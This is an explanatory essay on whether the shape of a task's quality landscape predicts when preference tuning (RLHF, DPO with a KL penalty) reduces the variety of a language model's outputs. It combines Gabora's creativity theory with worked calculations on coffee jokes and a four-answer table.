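# Does landscape shape predict when preference tuning reduces the variety of a language model's outputs?

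## How preference tuning works and how variety is measured

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People, or models used in their place, compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that is preferred. The tuned model is more useful and more pleasant to read, but when asked the same question many times, it usually gives fewer different answers than it did before tuning. Researchers call a large loss in variety "diversity collapse" or "mode collapse".

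One possible explanation for when preference tuning reduces variety borrows the idea of a fitness landscape from evolutionary biology. In this landscape, each possible answer to a task has a height that reflects its quality, and similar answers are close together. A sum has a single peak, while a request for a joke has many. If the shape of the landscape determines how much variety tuning removes, tuning should make answers to the sum more alike and leave the jokes varied. Testing this idea requires knowing how tuning changes a model and how to measure the variety of a set of texts.

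### From base model to tuned model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole output y given prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each output is one draw from this distribution over possible outputs, so variety can only be seen across many draws.

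*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Tell me a joke about coffee" as its running example. In this example, the model before tuning spreads its probability over several jokes: the coffee that files a police report because it got mugged, the sad coffee called "depresso", and the cold brew on a gap year. After tuning, the model gives the mugging joke all five times it is asked.

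Preference tuning starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text and has no particular tendency to answer a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that continues a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. A base model might well follow the coffee request with a request for a joke about tea.

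Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue training with the same next-token objective, but compute the loss only on the answer's tokens. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used roughly 10,000 examples. The open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million, most of them synthetic. After SFT, a model asked for a joke replies with one. But SFT cannot teach the model that one passable joke is better than another, because it only provides answers to imitate.

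Comparisons supply that information, and they are cheap, since choosing between two jokes is much easier than writing a good one. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, drew on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

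$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half of their comparisons, and a response that leads by one point wins 73%. Disagreement between raters therefore appears only as a smaller lead. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a disagreement rate of 37% for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons, though much of that may be random noise.

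Scores for jokes that people have already judged don't cover new jokes, so developers train a reward model to predict scores for those. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Training lowers −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons, which pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The trained model can score any answer, including ones nobody has written yet, and these scores are the heights of the reward landscape. This landscape may differ from the task landscape, which records how appropriate the answers really are.

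In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Because the reward model is an imperfect proxy, unrestrained training would end up exploiting its mistakes. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference tuning (in most full pipelines, the SFT model):

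$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the tuned model's own outputs, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and it is zero when the tuned and reference models agree exactly. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Kirk and colleagues used β = 0.05, and Slocum and colleagues put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1.

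The coffee jokes show how small these numbers are. Suppose the reference model gives each of four jokes a probability of one quarter. A tuned model that produced only the mugging joke would have a KL divergence of log 4, about 1.39, so at β = 0.05 the penalty would be 0.07. Now suppose raters choose the mugging joke over each of the others 53% of the time, barely more than chance. By the Bradley-Terry formula, its score is 0.12 above theirs and 0.09 above the average of all four. This slight preference outweighs the penalty, so the model with one joke beats the model that keeps all four in equal shares. The best compromise lies somewhere between the two.

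Slocum and colleagues point out that the penalty combines an entropy term, which favours spreading probability over many outputs, with a cross-entropy term, which favours outputs that were already probable under the reference model. A single coefficient, β, controls both terms, so a developer who lowers it to let the model depart further from the reference also weakens the term that favours varied outputs.

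Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, has the same optimum as RLHF but needs no separate reward model. For any reward function, the objective has one best distribution, under which the reward of an answer equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels. Training on the stored pairs then raises the ratio for the chosen answer relative to the ratio for the rejected one. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but in its basic form it learns only from answers already in the dataset, so the shared optimum does not guarantee that the two methods produce the same model.

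Some tasks need no raters. A program can compare the final answer to a sum with the correct one, or run a piece of code against tests, and reward whatever passes. Such verifiable rewards differ from learned preferences in a way that matters for the landscape question: a plain pass-or-fail check gives every correct answer the same height, however conventional or odd, while a reward model can rank one correct answer above another. No such check exists for coffee jokes. A common algorithm for this kind of training, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable and the others less so. The Olmo 3 family of open models went through a variant of it with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

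Few released models still follow the plain three-step recipe of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning. Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which developers train ten or so specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to reproduce the specialists' behaviour. A drop in variety between a base model and a finished chatbot is therefore weak evidence about preference tuning in particular. Better evidence comes from models whose developers released a copy after every stage.

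### Putting a number on variety

Most studies draw a fixed number of outputs for each prompt, score each set, and average the scores over many prompts. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts at temperature 1. Temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities during sampling, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged. Karouzos and colleagues also drew 16 outputs, but at temperature 0.6, which yields less variety from the same model. Such differences in temperature are enough to make raw scores from different studies incomparable.

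The oldest measures count distinct n-grams, that is, different sequences of one, two or more words. Longer texts contain more different sequences simply by being longer, so both studies divide the count by the number that chance would produce at that length. The trouble with counting words is easy to see. Here are three outputs for the coffee prompt:

- Why did the coffee file a police report? It got mugged.
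- What made an espresso phone the cops? Somebody mugged it.
- A latte called 911 after being mugged.

And here are three others:

- Why did the coffee file a police report? It got mugged.
- Why did the coffee go to therapy? It felt depresso.
- Why did the coffee take a gap year? It wanted to find itself.

The first set, one joke told three times, has 23 different words out of 28, or 82%. The second set, three different jokes, has 22 out of 34, or 65%, so the first set is more varied by this simple count.

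The same thing happens in real models. On story-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that one tuned version of Olmo 3 scored far higher than its base model on distinct word sequences (0.80 against 0.23), while its variety of meaning fell by more than half. Whether tuning raises or lowers variety can also depend on the task. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that preference tuning lowered variety of wording and syntax in programming and raised it in creative writing. A study that measures only wording can therefore miss a loss of variety in meaning, or report a loss when the ideas are as varied as before.

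Measures of meaning use sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate neural network produces for each output. Each list is a point in a space where texts of similar meaning lie close together. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of outputs, so zero means that all the outputs lie at the same point. The three muggings should score low and the three different jokes higher. Both studies also check logic with a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Outputs that imply each other score near 0, unrelated ones near 1, and contradictory ones above 1.

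An average distance of 0.12 is hard to picture, and the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), turns the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. The calculation starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of outputs, divided by the number of outputs. The eigenvalues λ of this table, which describe how many independent directions the outputs spread along, add up to one, like probabilities. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

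$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all n outputs are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). Ten outputs split evenly between two unrelated jokes score 2. If nine of the ten are the same joke, the score is about 1.4, because the model has nearly stopped using the other. A mode is a group of similar outputs that a model produces often. Doubling the number of equally common, unrelated modes doubles the score. Karouzos and colleagues caution that a Vendi score does not independently confirm the average distance when both use the same embeddings.

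Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) designed *NoveltyBench* to measure the variety that matters to users. It counts two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and new character names count as one. The team labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier sorts each set of outputs into groups of equivalent answers, and the score is the number of groups. This measure comes closest to the everyday meaning of variety, but the classifier agreed with the human labels on only 79% of the 100 pairs held back for testing. A simpler method is to count concrete features. Slocum and colleagues generated 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member and recorded the doctor's name and gender. A model tuned with DPO repeatedly named the doctor Amelia.

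Researchers disagree about how far to trust the automatic measures, and both sides cite the same 2021 study by Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant. Kirk and colleagues cite it as evidence that their three measures agree well with human judgements of diversity, while Zhang, Diddee and colleagues cite it as evidence that existing measures often agree poorly with human judgements of content. Results are safest when they hold on several measures of meaning.

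Variety is also easy to increase if quality doesn't matter. When Slocum and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of their DPO model to 1.4, the stories became more diverse but partly turned into non-words. Wrong answers to a sum also raise the variety score, because there are many more of them than right answers. Some researchers therefore measure variety among good outputs only, which can change the result. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, the good outputs of preference-tuned models contained more duplicates in meaning than those of SFT models, but the tuned models produced so many more good outputs that they still had more useful variety.

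### Within a prompt, across prompts, across models

All these measures can be applied either to answers to a single prompt or to answers to many prompts. Variety within a prompt is the variety among repeated answers to one request, such as a hundred coffee jokes from the same model. For variety across prompts, Kirk and colleagues take one answer to each of many requests and score the pool. A model with one fixed joke for coffee and another for tea has no variety within a prompt but may have a good deal across prompts. *ORPO* (2024), which introduced a preference-tuning method without a reference model, reports a similar pattern in a small model tuned that way, which gave more uniform answers to any one prompt than its DPO counterpart but more varied answers across prompts.

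Outputs can also lack variety across models. In a post about their work, Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe asking for a coffee joke and getting the same one from every model they tried. Switching chatbots would not help a user in that case, and measuring a single model would not reveal the problem.

A landscape assigns a height to each possible answer to one task, so its shape bears most directly on how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. The relevant comparison is between this variation before and after tuning.

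## When originality costs appropriateness: the landscape account

The landscape explanation began in research on human creativity, as an argument over how to define it. Most psychologists use J. P. Guilford's 1950 definition, in which a creative idea is both original and appropriate, meaning that it suits the task. The psychologist Liane Gabora (2011) argued in *If Experts Converge on the Same Answer are they Less Creative* that this definition works on some tasks and fails on others, depending on the shape of the task's landscape.

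### The Scrabble puzzle

Gabora starts with a Scrabble position in which a group of beginners and a group of experts have the same board and the same letters. The beginners play many different words for varying scores, so as a group they rate high on originality and middling on appropriateness. The experts all play the one available seven-letter word, which earns 50 extra points. Their appropriateness is as high as possible, but their originality is zero because they all give the same answer. A definition that requires both qualities ranks the beginners above the experts. Gabora, who learned of the case from one of the world's hundred top-rated players, thinks this ranking is plainly wrong.

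She borrows the fitness landscape from biology to explain what has gone wrong. Sewall Wright introduced it in 1932 to show how reproductive success depends on genotype. Selection tends to carry a population uphill to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. Stuart Kauffman later described landscapes with adjustable ruggedness. In his model, a genotype has N genes, and each gene's contribution to fitness depends on K others. When K is zero, each gene can improve independently and the landscape has a single peak. As K grows, a change that improves one gene's contribution can reduce those of others, and the landscape develops many peaks.

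Biologists call this dependence between genes epistasis, and it can arise in behaviour too. Gabora and Firouzi (2012), in *Society Functions Best with an Intermediate Level of Creativity*, simulated agents that invent and copy body movements. Each movement puts each of six body parts into one of three positions, so there are 729 possible movements. Moving the arms symmetrically earns 1.5 points, and raising both arms scores the same as lowering both. But an agent that changes one arm at a time has to pass through an asymmetric, lower-scoring position to switch between them, so the two movements sit on separate peaks.

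In Gabora's 2011 paper, each point on the landscape is an idea, and its height is how appropriate the idea is. An answer is less original the more people give it. Her drawings mark each answer with a white circle, which is larger when more people give that answer.

### Four landscapes

On a flat landscape, every answer is equally appropriate, so an original answer is no less appropriate than a common one. Scrabble would be like this if every possible play earned the same points. Any answer is then better than none, and the only way to be more creative is to give an answer that few others give.

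On a single-peaked landscape, one answer is clearly the best, and appropriateness rises with every step towards it. As people get better at the task, their answers move closer to the peak and become more alike, which makes the answers more appropriate but less original. Gabora places most intelligence tests on this kind of landscape, along with the Remote Associates Test, in which people look for the one word that links three others, as "cheese" links "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake".

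The trade-off is more extreme on what Gabora calls a needle-in-the-haystack landscape, where one answer is good and all the others are equally bad, however close they are to it. A safe's combination is an example, since getting one digit wrong is no better than getting six wrong. She says the Scrabble position more or less fits this description.

A rugged landscape has several peaks of comparable height with valleys between them. The squares that double or triple a score make Scrabble more rugged, because similar plays can earn very different scores. Gabora's other example is a test in which people list as many uses for a brick as they can. Many answers are acceptable and others are poor. A person can give a more creative answer by finding a better use or a rarer one, so the standard definition works.

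Her claim about rugged landscapes is only that they make it possible for a rare answer to be as good as a common one. She holds that creativity rises with both originality and appropriateness, but she does not claim that original answers tend to be more appropriate.

Her account of single-peaked tasks also depends on who is answering, because the landscape alone does not determine how many people give each answer. If only one beginner in fifty found the seven-letter word, it would be the best answer in the group and also one of the rarest. More original answers start to be less appropriate only when many of the solvers can find the peak.

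### Why experts agree

Gabora uses this picture to distinguish two reasons why experts give unoriginal answers. One is that the task sometimes allows only one good answer, and the experts agree because they have all found it. In that case, she is willing to call them more creative than the beginners. She expects such cases to be common, because people have little incentive to become experts at something where every answer is equally good.

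In other cases the expert is the limitation. Long practice can make people rely on familiar methods, and on a rugged landscape they may get stuck on a local peak, an answer better than any similar answer but not the best available. Other answers that are both original and appropriate still exist, and a beginner with a fresh approach may find one.

We cannot tell from agreement alone which reason applies. The OECD's *Seven Questions About Creativity and Creative Thinking* analyses nearly 38,000 responses from 14,830 students who took the PISA 2022 test of creative thinking. In two of the test's problem-solving tasks, the five most common types of idea made up over 60% of all ideas. *Thinking outside or inside the box*, the OECD's chapter on these tasks, discusses this as a possible "fixation effect", in which known solutions keep people from finding new ones. Yet students whose ideas followed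 common themes scored higher for quality than those with uncommon ideas. These students may have converged on the best peaks, or the judges may have preferred familiar ideas.

Landscapes can also differ from person to person. Gabora proposes that scientific and artistic landscapes are equally rugged, although artistic ones might seem to have more peaks because two painters are less likely to produce the same painting than two scientists are to reach the same result. Scientists share the same peaks because they study the same physical world, while artists express their own experience, so each artist's peaks may be just as pronounced but in different places, where other people cannot easily see them. If audiences differ in the same way, a coffee joke that is nobody's favourite may get the highest average score.

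Gabora's paper is conceptual. It reports no data, and she assigns tasks to landscapes by reasoning about them, without measuring their shape.

### Searching for a better answer

Gabora describes the solutions that solvers reach but says less about how they search for them. Jennings models that search in *Adjusting the Novelty Thermostat*, representing creators as agents on a fitness landscape. The novelty of a solution is its distance from the solutions already known, and its appropriateness is its height. Each agent moves from point to point, accepting or rejecting new solutions based on a combination of novelty and appropriateness.

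Agents in this model easily find new solutions close to known ones, and they soon reach a local peak, which becomes the standard for judging other solutions. A significantly better solution must be far away, but most distant points are low, so distance alone doesn't indicate quality. Jennings concludes that exceptional solutions are always novel, but that they are exceptional because of their height.

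Novelty has a separate effect only when a new solution is no better than the old ones. An agent that accepts such a solution because it is different may leave its local peak and eventually reach a higher one. Jennings compares the reward for novelty to the temperature in simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts many worse solutions early in the search and fewer as the temperature falls. (This is different from a language model's sampling temperature, which affects the choice of the next token.) As in annealing, the results depended heavily on how the weight on novelty changed over time.

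The model adds a difficulty to Gabora's account of rugged tasks. Several good answers may exist, but an agent that accepts only improvements cannot move from the first peak it reaches to another of the same height.

### One rule for every task

Some psychologists don't think the definition of creativity should change with the task. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, starts by defining creativity as the product of originality and adaptiveness, C = O × A. Someone who invents the wheel today has a useful idea with no originality, while someone who builds an aeroplane out of cinderblocks has an original idea that doesn't work, because the aeroplane can't fly. Adding the two qualities would make both ideas look very creative, but multiplying them gives zero for both. Simonton then includes surprise as a third factor, because the US Patent Office requires an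 invention to be new, useful and non-obvious.

Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, gives a version for ideas in one person's head:

$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

Here p is the initial probability that the person produces the idea, so 1 − p is its originality. The idea's usefulness is u, and v is the person's prior knowledge of that usefulness, so 1 − v is the surprise. An unlikely idea (p = 0.1) that proves very useful (u = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (v = 0.5) scores about 0.41.

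If the seven-letter word comes to the Scrabble experts at once and they know it will earn the bonus, p and v are both close to 1, so the play's creativity under this rule is close to zero. Simonton accepts such results. He holds that ideas that come entirely from expertise are obvious, and he classes the answer to a multiplication problem as useful but not creative. He and Gabora therefore disagree to some extent about which achievements to call creative.

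The choice of rule still matters in practice. Suppose that on a single-peaked task appropriateness falls steadily from 1 at the peak to 0 at the edge, while originality rises from 0 to 1. Their product is largest halfway down the slope, so an answer that is only half right gets the highest creativity score. On a rugged task, a rare answer at the top of a peak gets the highest score, which is much more sensible. Researchers now apply such products to language models. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026), for example, defines creativity as novelty multiplied by quality. Gabora's argument implies that such a score means something different for an arithmetic problem than for a story.

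Human judgements partly fit both views. In *Are Creative Ideas Novel and Useful?*, Diedrich, Benedek and colleagues (2015) had 18 judges rate ideas from 1,500 people. Usefulness predicted creativity only among highly novel ideas, much as a product rule implies. But novelty mattered more overall, whereas a simple product gives the two qualities equal weight.

The balance between novelty and usefulness also shifts with the task. In *Evaluating Creativity*, Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022) asked people to rate 48 unusual uses for a table or a shoe and 10 real proposals for reviving declining cities. They estimated how much novelty and usefulness contributed to each person's ratings of creativity. For the objects, the average weight was 0.48 on novelty and 0.08 on usefulness; for the city proposals, it was 0.38 and 0.24. Gabora similarly suggested in *Creativity* (2019) that originality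 may count for more in the arts and appropriateness for more in science and technology.

These findings support a definition that varies with the task. They do not establish a trade-off between originality and usefulness, because people can value usefulness more on one task than on another even if original ideas are no less useful.

### Are original ideas less appropriate?

If Gabora is right, the correlation between originality and appropriateness should be strongly negative on tasks with one peak and weaker or absent on tasks with many. The human studies do not sort their tasks by landscape, but several are still relevant.

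In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) collected 2,800 ideas for new features of everyday products such as backpacks and refrigerators, half from people and half from seven language models. About ten people rated each idea, scoring originality, feasibility and utility separately. The researchers report that asking for inspiration from an unrelated domain can move such qualities in opposite directions. Feasibility and utility are both reasonable meanings of "appropriate", so how much originality reduces appropriateness may depend on which one is used as the height of the landscape.

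Mathematical modelling tasks show little sign of a trade-off between originality and adequacy. *Can mathematical modelling work as a creativity-demanding activity?* reports correlations between the two of −0.11, 0.16 and 0.10 on three tasks, none of them significant. In *Creativity, Originality, and Appropriateness*, Runco, Illies and Eisenman (2005) gave 170 students either realistic or unrealistic problems. Students produced more appropriate ideas for the realistic problems and more original and varied ideas for the unrealistic ones. Scores for originality and appropriateness shared only 7% of their variance, so neither predicts the other well.

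The Alternate Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, is harder to reconcile with Gabora's account. She would class it as rugged, yet *What Enables Novel Thoughts?* reports a correlation of −0.40 between novelty and usefulness on this task. *CreativityNeuro* (2026), which studies how to steer language models towards less predictable answers, reports −0.49 between originality and utility on the same task.

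These correlations do not refute Gabora's claim that good answers can differ from one another, because they measure the average relationship between originality and appropriateness across all answers, including those in the valleys. Propping a door open with a brick is common and useful. Grinding the brick into red pigment is rare but also useful, while using it as a pillow, a comb or a soup ingredient is rare and useless. The rare answers in this small set are worse on average, even though the pigment is a good one. Jennings's model has the same pattern, since most of the distant points are low. A more direct test of Gabora's claim would set a standard of quality and count how many different answers meet it.

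In the data of Lloyd-Cox and colleagues, novelty and usefulness correlate at −0.09 for the uses of objects and at 0.49 for the city proposals. This comparison seems to support her most clearly, but the figures come from averaging each person's ratings and then correlating the averages across people. The 0.49 means that people who gave high marks for novelty also tended to give high marks for usefulness, which doesn't show whether the more novel proposals were the more useful ones.

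Greater originality therefore seems to reduce appropriateness more on some tasks than on others, but none of these studies shows that the number of peaks is the reason.

### From one person's idea to one model's outputs

Psychologists usually ask how original one person's idea is compared with other people's ideas. Applying the landscape account to preference tuning means asking instead how much one model's answers to the same prompt vary.

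Individual creativity can rise while collective variety falls. In an online experiment by Doshi and Hauser, some writers received story ideas from a language model. Readers judged their stories to be more creative, but the stories were also more similar to each other, than stories by people who wrote alone.

Gabora's Scrabble puzzle already concerns groups, which makes the change easier. The circles in her drawings show how many people give each answer. If repeated samples from one model replace the people, the size of a circle becomes the probability of that answer. Simonton's measure of originality, 1 − p, then gives a measure of spread. His p describes one person's thinking, but suppose that it stands for the probability that the model produces a particular joke. If the model tells joke i with probability p_i, the average originality of its jokes is

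$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = 1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

A model that tells four coffee jokes equally often has an average originality of 0.75. Suppose that after tuning it tells the mugging joke 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Each rare joke's originality rises from 0.75 to 0.99, but the average falls to 0.06. A user who gets a rare joke receives a more original answer than before, although the model has become far less varied.

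Gabora's paper contains nothing about language models. The following four predictions extend her argument to preference tuning:

1. On a flat task, tuning should leave variety alone, because no answer is better than another.
2. On a single-peaked task, variety should fall as quality rises, because better answers lie closer together.
3. On a rugged task, a model can keep both variety and quality, because good answers exist on several peaks.
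4. If variety does fall on a rugged task, training has missed good answers.

Asking for a random digit has a flat landscape, asking for a sum has one with a single peak, and asking for a joke about coffee has a rugged one. The predictions assume that the reward landscape has the same shape as the task landscape, and that training moves a model over the reward landscape roughly as a search would.

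The prediction about single-peaked tasks concerns the content of answers, since a model can explain the same correct sum in many ways. It also needs the same qualification as the Scrabble example, because variety and quality can rise together at first when the model starts out consistently wrong. Suppose a base model gives one particular wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time. Its average originality is 0.18. Training that brings the right answer up to 50% raises the average to 0.5, and the average falls back to 0.18 only when the right answer reaches 90%.

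For rugged tasks, the landscape account is only a claim about what is possible. If a tuned model tells one joke, some other training could still have kept four good ones, so the result does not refute the account. To show that training has missed good answers, researchers need evidence that the lost jokes were about as good as the one that survived. If only bad jokes have disappeared, the model has just moved out of the low-quality regions of the landscape.

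Even then, the comparison with an expert stuck on a local peak is imperfect, because the expert never found the other peaks. If a base model produced four good jokes and the tuned model produces only one, training has made the model stop producing answers it had already found.

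## What the tuning objective asks for on each kind of landscape

A tuned model may tell only one joke where the base model told four. This could be because training fell short of its objective, or because a model that tells one joke scores highest on that objective. We can separate these explanations by assuming that training succeeds perfectly and working out what the model would then output.

### Reward without a penalty

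The simplest objective is the average reward with no KL penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best model under this objective gives all its probability to the highest-scoring output, because any probability on a lower-scoring output reduces the average. If the mugging joke scores 0.12 above the other three coffee jokes, the best model outputs only that joke, and the same would be true if the lead were 0.0001.

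The optimum would still be a single output even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text. Korbak and colleagues add that they would not want a model to give only one output even if that output were the best. This seems too strong for an arithmetic problem, where a model that always gives the right answer has lost nothing of value. They partly allow for such cases in a footnote on translation and summarisation, where a user may want only the best output for a given text. Even there, they think varied outputs are useful because they show how uncertain the model is, and because comparing many samples can yield a better answer than taking the most probable one.

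When several outputs tie for the highest reward, maximizing reward alone doesn't determine how often the model should produce each one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines this case for pass-or-fail rewards, which give every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0. A model that always repeats one correct answer earns an average reward of 1, and so does a model that divides its outputs among a thousand correct answers in any proportions.

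### The target distribution

The KL penalty settles the matter by picking out one best distribution. For a fixed prompt, both parts of the objective are averages over the model's own outputs, so they fit inside a single average:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

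The last denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all outputs. Dividing it by its actual sum, Z, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In terms of this new distribution, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. The objective is therefore largest when the model matches the target distribution, π*. An output's share of the target is its base probability (its probability under the reference model) multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that all the shares add up to 1.

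Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the target is the prior updated on that evidence. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. They credit the penalty with keeping tuned models fluent and diverse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives a stronger corollary, that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer with some base probability keeps some probability in the target. The mathematics is right, but an answer's probability can be above zero and still so small that no user will ever see it. The formula therefore allows extreme concentration, which is what collapse means in practice.

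### Comparing two answers

Z is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. It cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The log-ratio of two outputs' probabilities in the target is their log-ratio in the base model plus the difference in their rewards divided by β. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this equation to work out when the target itself lacks variety.

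If two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model at any β. An answer that starts out 15 times as probable as another with the same reward should still be 15 times as probable after tuning. Lowering β lets the tuned model move further from the base model, but it doesn't make the rarer answer more probable relative to the more common one.

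If two answers have equal base probabilities, the better one becomes e^(Δr/β) times as probable as the other, where Δr is its lead in reward. With a lead of 0.1, the factor is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001 it is roughly 10^43, so the other answer would practically never appear. GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 a commonly used value, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to train a model on school mathematics problems. But 0.001 is well below the range of 0.01 to 0.1 that Slocum and colleagues give for preference tuning. A small β also reduces variety less when a pass-or-fail check supplies the reward, because the large factor then favors right answers over wrong ones but leaves the right ones in their base proportions.

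The value of β matters only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If the base model told the four coffee jokes equally often, the mugging joke's reward lead of 0.12 would make it 11 times as probable as each of the others at β = 0.05. It would have 79% of the probability in the target distribution, and each of the others would have 7%. At β = 0.01, the mugging joke would have more than 99.99%.

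When both rewards and base probabilities differ, the two terms can pull in opposite directions. A rare answer with a higher reward and a common answer with a lower one have equal shares at exactly one value of β:

$$\beta=\frac{r(\text{rare})-r(\text{common})}{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{common})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{rare})}$$

The tuned model gives the common answer more probability than the rare one when β is above this value, and less when β is below it. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One peak had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the base model, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of −5.95. The formula gives a balance point of 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and the more likely peak in the simulation did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

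### Four answers, several landscapes

The table applies these rules to whole landscapes, using an example task with four possible answers, A to D. The base model gives them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The last column is the average originality defined earlier, 1 − Σp², which is 0.70 for the base model.

| Reward landscape | Rewards (A, B, C, D) | β | Target shares (A, B, C, D) | Average originality |
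|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.70 |
| One peak, on the rarest answer | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.1 | D over 99.9% | 0.001 |
| Two equal peaks | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.1 | 80%, 0%, 0%, 20% | 0.32 |
| Two unequal peaks | 0.9, 0, 0, 1 | 0.1 | 60%, 0%, 0%, 40% | 0.48 |
| The same unequal peaks | 0.9, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | D over 99.9% | under 0.001 |
| The same unequal peaks | 0.9, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 56%, 17%, 11%, 15% | 0.62 |

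A flat reward multiplies every base probability by the same number, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives back the base model exactly. When the reward has a single peak, the answer at the peak gets almost all the probability, even if it is the rarest answer in the base model. At β = 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies D's weight by about 22,000, which is more than enough to offset its low base probability. These two rows match the landscape account's predictions for flat and single-peaked tasks.

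In the rows with two peaks, A and D keep their base ratio of four to one when their rewards are equal, which gives 80% and 20%. Lowering A's reward to 0.9 makes the outputs more varied, because D's slightly higher reward partly offsets its low base probability. Swapping the rewards, with 1.0 on A and 0.9 on D, would give A about 92% and D about 8%. A difference in quality can therefore raise or lower variety, depending on whether the base model already favoured the better answer.

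All three rows have the same landscape, with peaks of 0.9 and 1.0, so β alone changes the outcome. The two peaks balance at β = 0.072. At β = 0.01, almost all outputs are answer D, as if A had no peak. At β = 1, the model stays close to the base model and keeps its variety, but more than a quarter of its outputs are the worthless answers B and C.

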